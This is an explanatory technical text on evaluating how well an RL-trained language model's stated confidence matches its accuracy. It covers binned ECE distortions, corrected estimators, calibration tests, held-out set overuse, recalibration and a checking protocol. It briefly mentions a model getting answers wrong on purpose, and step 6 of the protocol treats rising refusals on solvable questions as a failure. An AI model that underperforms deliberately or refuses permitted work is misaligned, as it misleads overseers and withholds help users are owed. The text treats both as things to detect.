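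Several answers to one question carry less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If the 400 answers are four samples each for 100 questions, and the correlation in correctness between samples is 0.8, they carry about as much information as 118 independent answers, and the gap shrinks from 3.3 standard errors to 1.8. Wang and colleagues' 32 samples per AIME problem give 960 answers for each year's contest, but these cover only 30 problems. The safe way to calculate an interval is to resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each together.

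The number of wrong answers often limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. With 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03. With 380 right and 20 wrong, the standard error is about 0.05, so a test on easy questions can miss a substantial loss of discrimination.

### Better estimates than binned ECE

Sorting answers into groups distorts ECE in two opposite ways. First, errors within a group can cancel. If half the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 80% of the time, the group's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its measured error is zero even though every report is off by 0.08. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that grouping can never raise the true calibration error and often lowers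 it. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Second, chance raises ECE, because random deviations in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of around 80% in each of ten groups of 40 answers would have an ECE of about 0.05. With 400 answers per group, it would be 0.016. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get, so another method with an ECE of 0.02 would not be meaningfully better.

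Finer groups reduce the first distortion and increase the second. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each group's squared gap:

(confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (n − 1)

For the answers marked "90%" with 85% accuracy, the squared gap is 0.0025. With 400 answers, the correction is 0.0003, so nearly all the gap remains. With 50, it is 0.0026, which cancels the gap. With this correction, the number of answers needed for an accurate estimate provably grows with the square root of the number of groups, instead of in proportion to it. The proof assumes that no group is too small, so the boundaries are set to put equal numbers of answers in each. Stated confidence usually takes only a few values, so each common value can be its own group, which avoids the first distortion.

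#### Testing for miscalibration

A statistical test checks whether chance alone could explain the observed gaps. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces one for continuous confidence scores, such as token probabilities. It calculates a corrected error like the one above for several group sizes, compares each with the values a calibrated model would produce, and reports miscalibration if any is too large, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right number of groups. Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can work if accuracy can change arbitrarily with confidence, so a pass always depends on assuming that accuracy changes smoothly.

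When a model states its confidence using only a few fixed values, an older chi-squared test is enough. Each value q contributes n × (accuracy − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q)), where n is the number of answers given with that confidence, and the developer compares the total with a standard chi-squared table. The 400 answers marked "90%" contribute 11.1, while the average contribution would be 1 if the model were calibrated. Reports of exactly 100% need separate treatment because the formula divides by zero, and a single wrong answer shows that the model is miscalibrated at that value.

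Neither test measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence passes both. With enough data, both tests will also flag a gap between confidence and accuracy that is too small to matter.

#### Smooth measures

ECE can also jump when the model's confidence barely changes. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common questions, one the model always gets wrong and one it always gets right. Confidence of 0.5 on both gives an ECE of 0, but 0.499 on the first and 0.501 on the second gives 0.499. Binning doesn't reliably help, because ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5 and still give 0.499, while eleven put both values in one bin and give 0.

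They propose instead measuring the average amount a model's reports would have to move to become calibrated, which is 0.001 in the example. The smooth calibration error approximates a version of this distance and doesn't jump when the reports change slightly. For anyone who still uses ordinary groups, they recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average group width to the measured error. This gives an upper bound on the distance, but a loose one, since ten groups add 0.1.

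SmoothECE, a later measure, smooths the gaps across neighboring confidence values instead of dividing those values into groups. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as much faster to compute on large datasets than the smooth calibration error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies it to language models with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 to make the results comparable with ordinary ECE. At that width, a SmoothECE of 0.03 guarantees that a measure closely related to the distance from calibration is at most 0.08.

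These measures also leave out discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods, because they didn't show how well each method separated the outcomes. Developers should report AUROC and the Brier score alongside whichever estimator they prefer.

### When the held-out set becomes a target

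A developer who uses the same held-out set to choose among many versions of a model is optimizing against it, even though the model never trains on it. Suppose 50 saved versions all have a true ECE of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.015. The lowest of the 50 measurements will average 0.066, and with 1,000 versions it will average 0.051, but the chosen version would still average 0.10 on fresh questions. Measurement errors tend to be similar across versions saved from a single run, which weakens the effect. Adjusting the training after each result can strengthen it, because the developer is then searching for whatever scores well on those particular questions.

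Hartline and colleagues found that ECE and similar measures are biased toward uniform confidence, and more data won't fix this. The Brier score is therefore a safer basis for choosing a version, with ECE and AUROC as separate requirements.

Fresh questions are the most complete remedy for reuse. Forecasting supplies them continually, but new labelled questions in medicine or law are expensive. A cheaper remedy is a sealed final test, which someone outside the training team keeps and runs once, after the developer has chosen a version. The published result should come from this test. If the model fails and the developer goes back to training, the test becomes an ordinary validation set, and the next version needs a new sealed test.

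Developers can limit reuse of a held-out test by setting a maximum number of evaluations in advance and logging each one. The team that holds the data can also withhold exact scores and report only whether a new version beats the previous best by more than two standard errors, which makes developers less likely to select a version because of noise. None of these remedies makes the questions more representative. If a sealed test was made from a random split, its questions still come from the same distribution as the training data.

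### Recalibrating on held-out answers

If a model is poorly calibrated but its confidence is still generally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, adjusting the confidence levels it reports may take less work than retraining it. The developer has to fit the adjustment rule on answers not used in training.

Kumar and colleagues compare two standard approaches. Scaling methods fit a simple curve with a few parameters, so they need few labels, but their remaining error is hard to measure because their output is continuous. Histogram binning groups the reported confidences and replaces each one with its group's accuracy. Its remaining error is measurable, but it needs more labels, by a factor of about the number of groups. Their own method fits a curve, divides its outputs into groups of equal size, and replaces each output with its group's average. With 1,000 labelled images and 100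 groups per class, this method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Fitting the rule, choosing the groups and measuring the error each need separate data. Almost any rule would look good if its error were measured on the answers used to fit it. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues split 50,000 labelled images into 20,000 for fitting the rule, 5,000 for choosing the groups and 25,000 for measuring the error.

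Recalibration adds no discrimination and can't repair answers that a model gets wrong on purpose. It also depends on new questions being similar to those used to fit the correction. Suppose a model's answers at 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time in mathematics, so recalibration converts 0.9 to 0.8. If such answers are right only 55% of the time in law, the corrected confidence is still 25 points too high there. Training a second model to produce the confidence doesn't avoid this problem, as Damani and colleagues found with their separate predictor.

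A small number of labels from the new subject helps a great deal. With 200 labelled legal answers given at 0.9 confidence, the developer would know the accuracy of those answers to within about 7 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues leave open the problem of keeping a model calibrated without such labels when the data change. The developer also has to refit the rule after any further training, because the same stated confidence may then correspond to a different accuracy.

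### A short protocol

The table lists the checks in order of how much work they take, starting with the least. The developer should run them on both the starting model and the trained one, before any recalibration, and set the thresholds before seeing results. The thresholds here are reasonable defaults for a general-purpose model, and riskier uses need stricter ones.

| Step | What it needs | What counts as failure |
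|---|---|---|
| 1. Count distinct confidence values | Existing outputs, no labels | One value covers over 80% of answers to a mix of easy and hard questions |
| 2. Measure ECE, overconfidence error, AUROC and Brier score | Labelled questions from a random split, with about 300 answers at each common confidence value | A gap of over 0.05 that is also above 3 standard errors; AUROC more than 2 standard errors below the starting model's; or a Brier score no better than that of a constant report |
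| 3. Compare accuracy and mean confidence across tasks | Two or more labelled sets, at least 20 points apart in accuracy | Confidence falls less than half as much as accuracy |
| 4. Repeat step 2 on new topics and difficulty levels | Topic labels and the starting model's success rates | A worse Brier score than the starting model's, or an ECE above 0.10 after correction for chance |
| 5. Sample each question 16 times | 16 times the computation, plus labels for most of the checks | AUROC near 0.5 on unanimous answers; rival answers that typically total over 1.2; or an untrained measure with a clearly higher AUROC than the trained one |
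| 6. Compare with correctness-only RL by difficulty | A second training run | The odds of a right answer fall clearly more on hard questions than on easy ones, or refusals rise on questions the other model usually solves |
| 7. Run the sealed test, including questions that resolve after training | New questions, months of waiting and a single use | Any of the failures in steps 2 to 4 |

If there is a gap in step 2 or 4 but AUROC is intact, the model needs to be recalibrated on labels from the affected subject, then measured again on separate answers. If AUROC has fallen or step 6 fails, the training itself needs to change.
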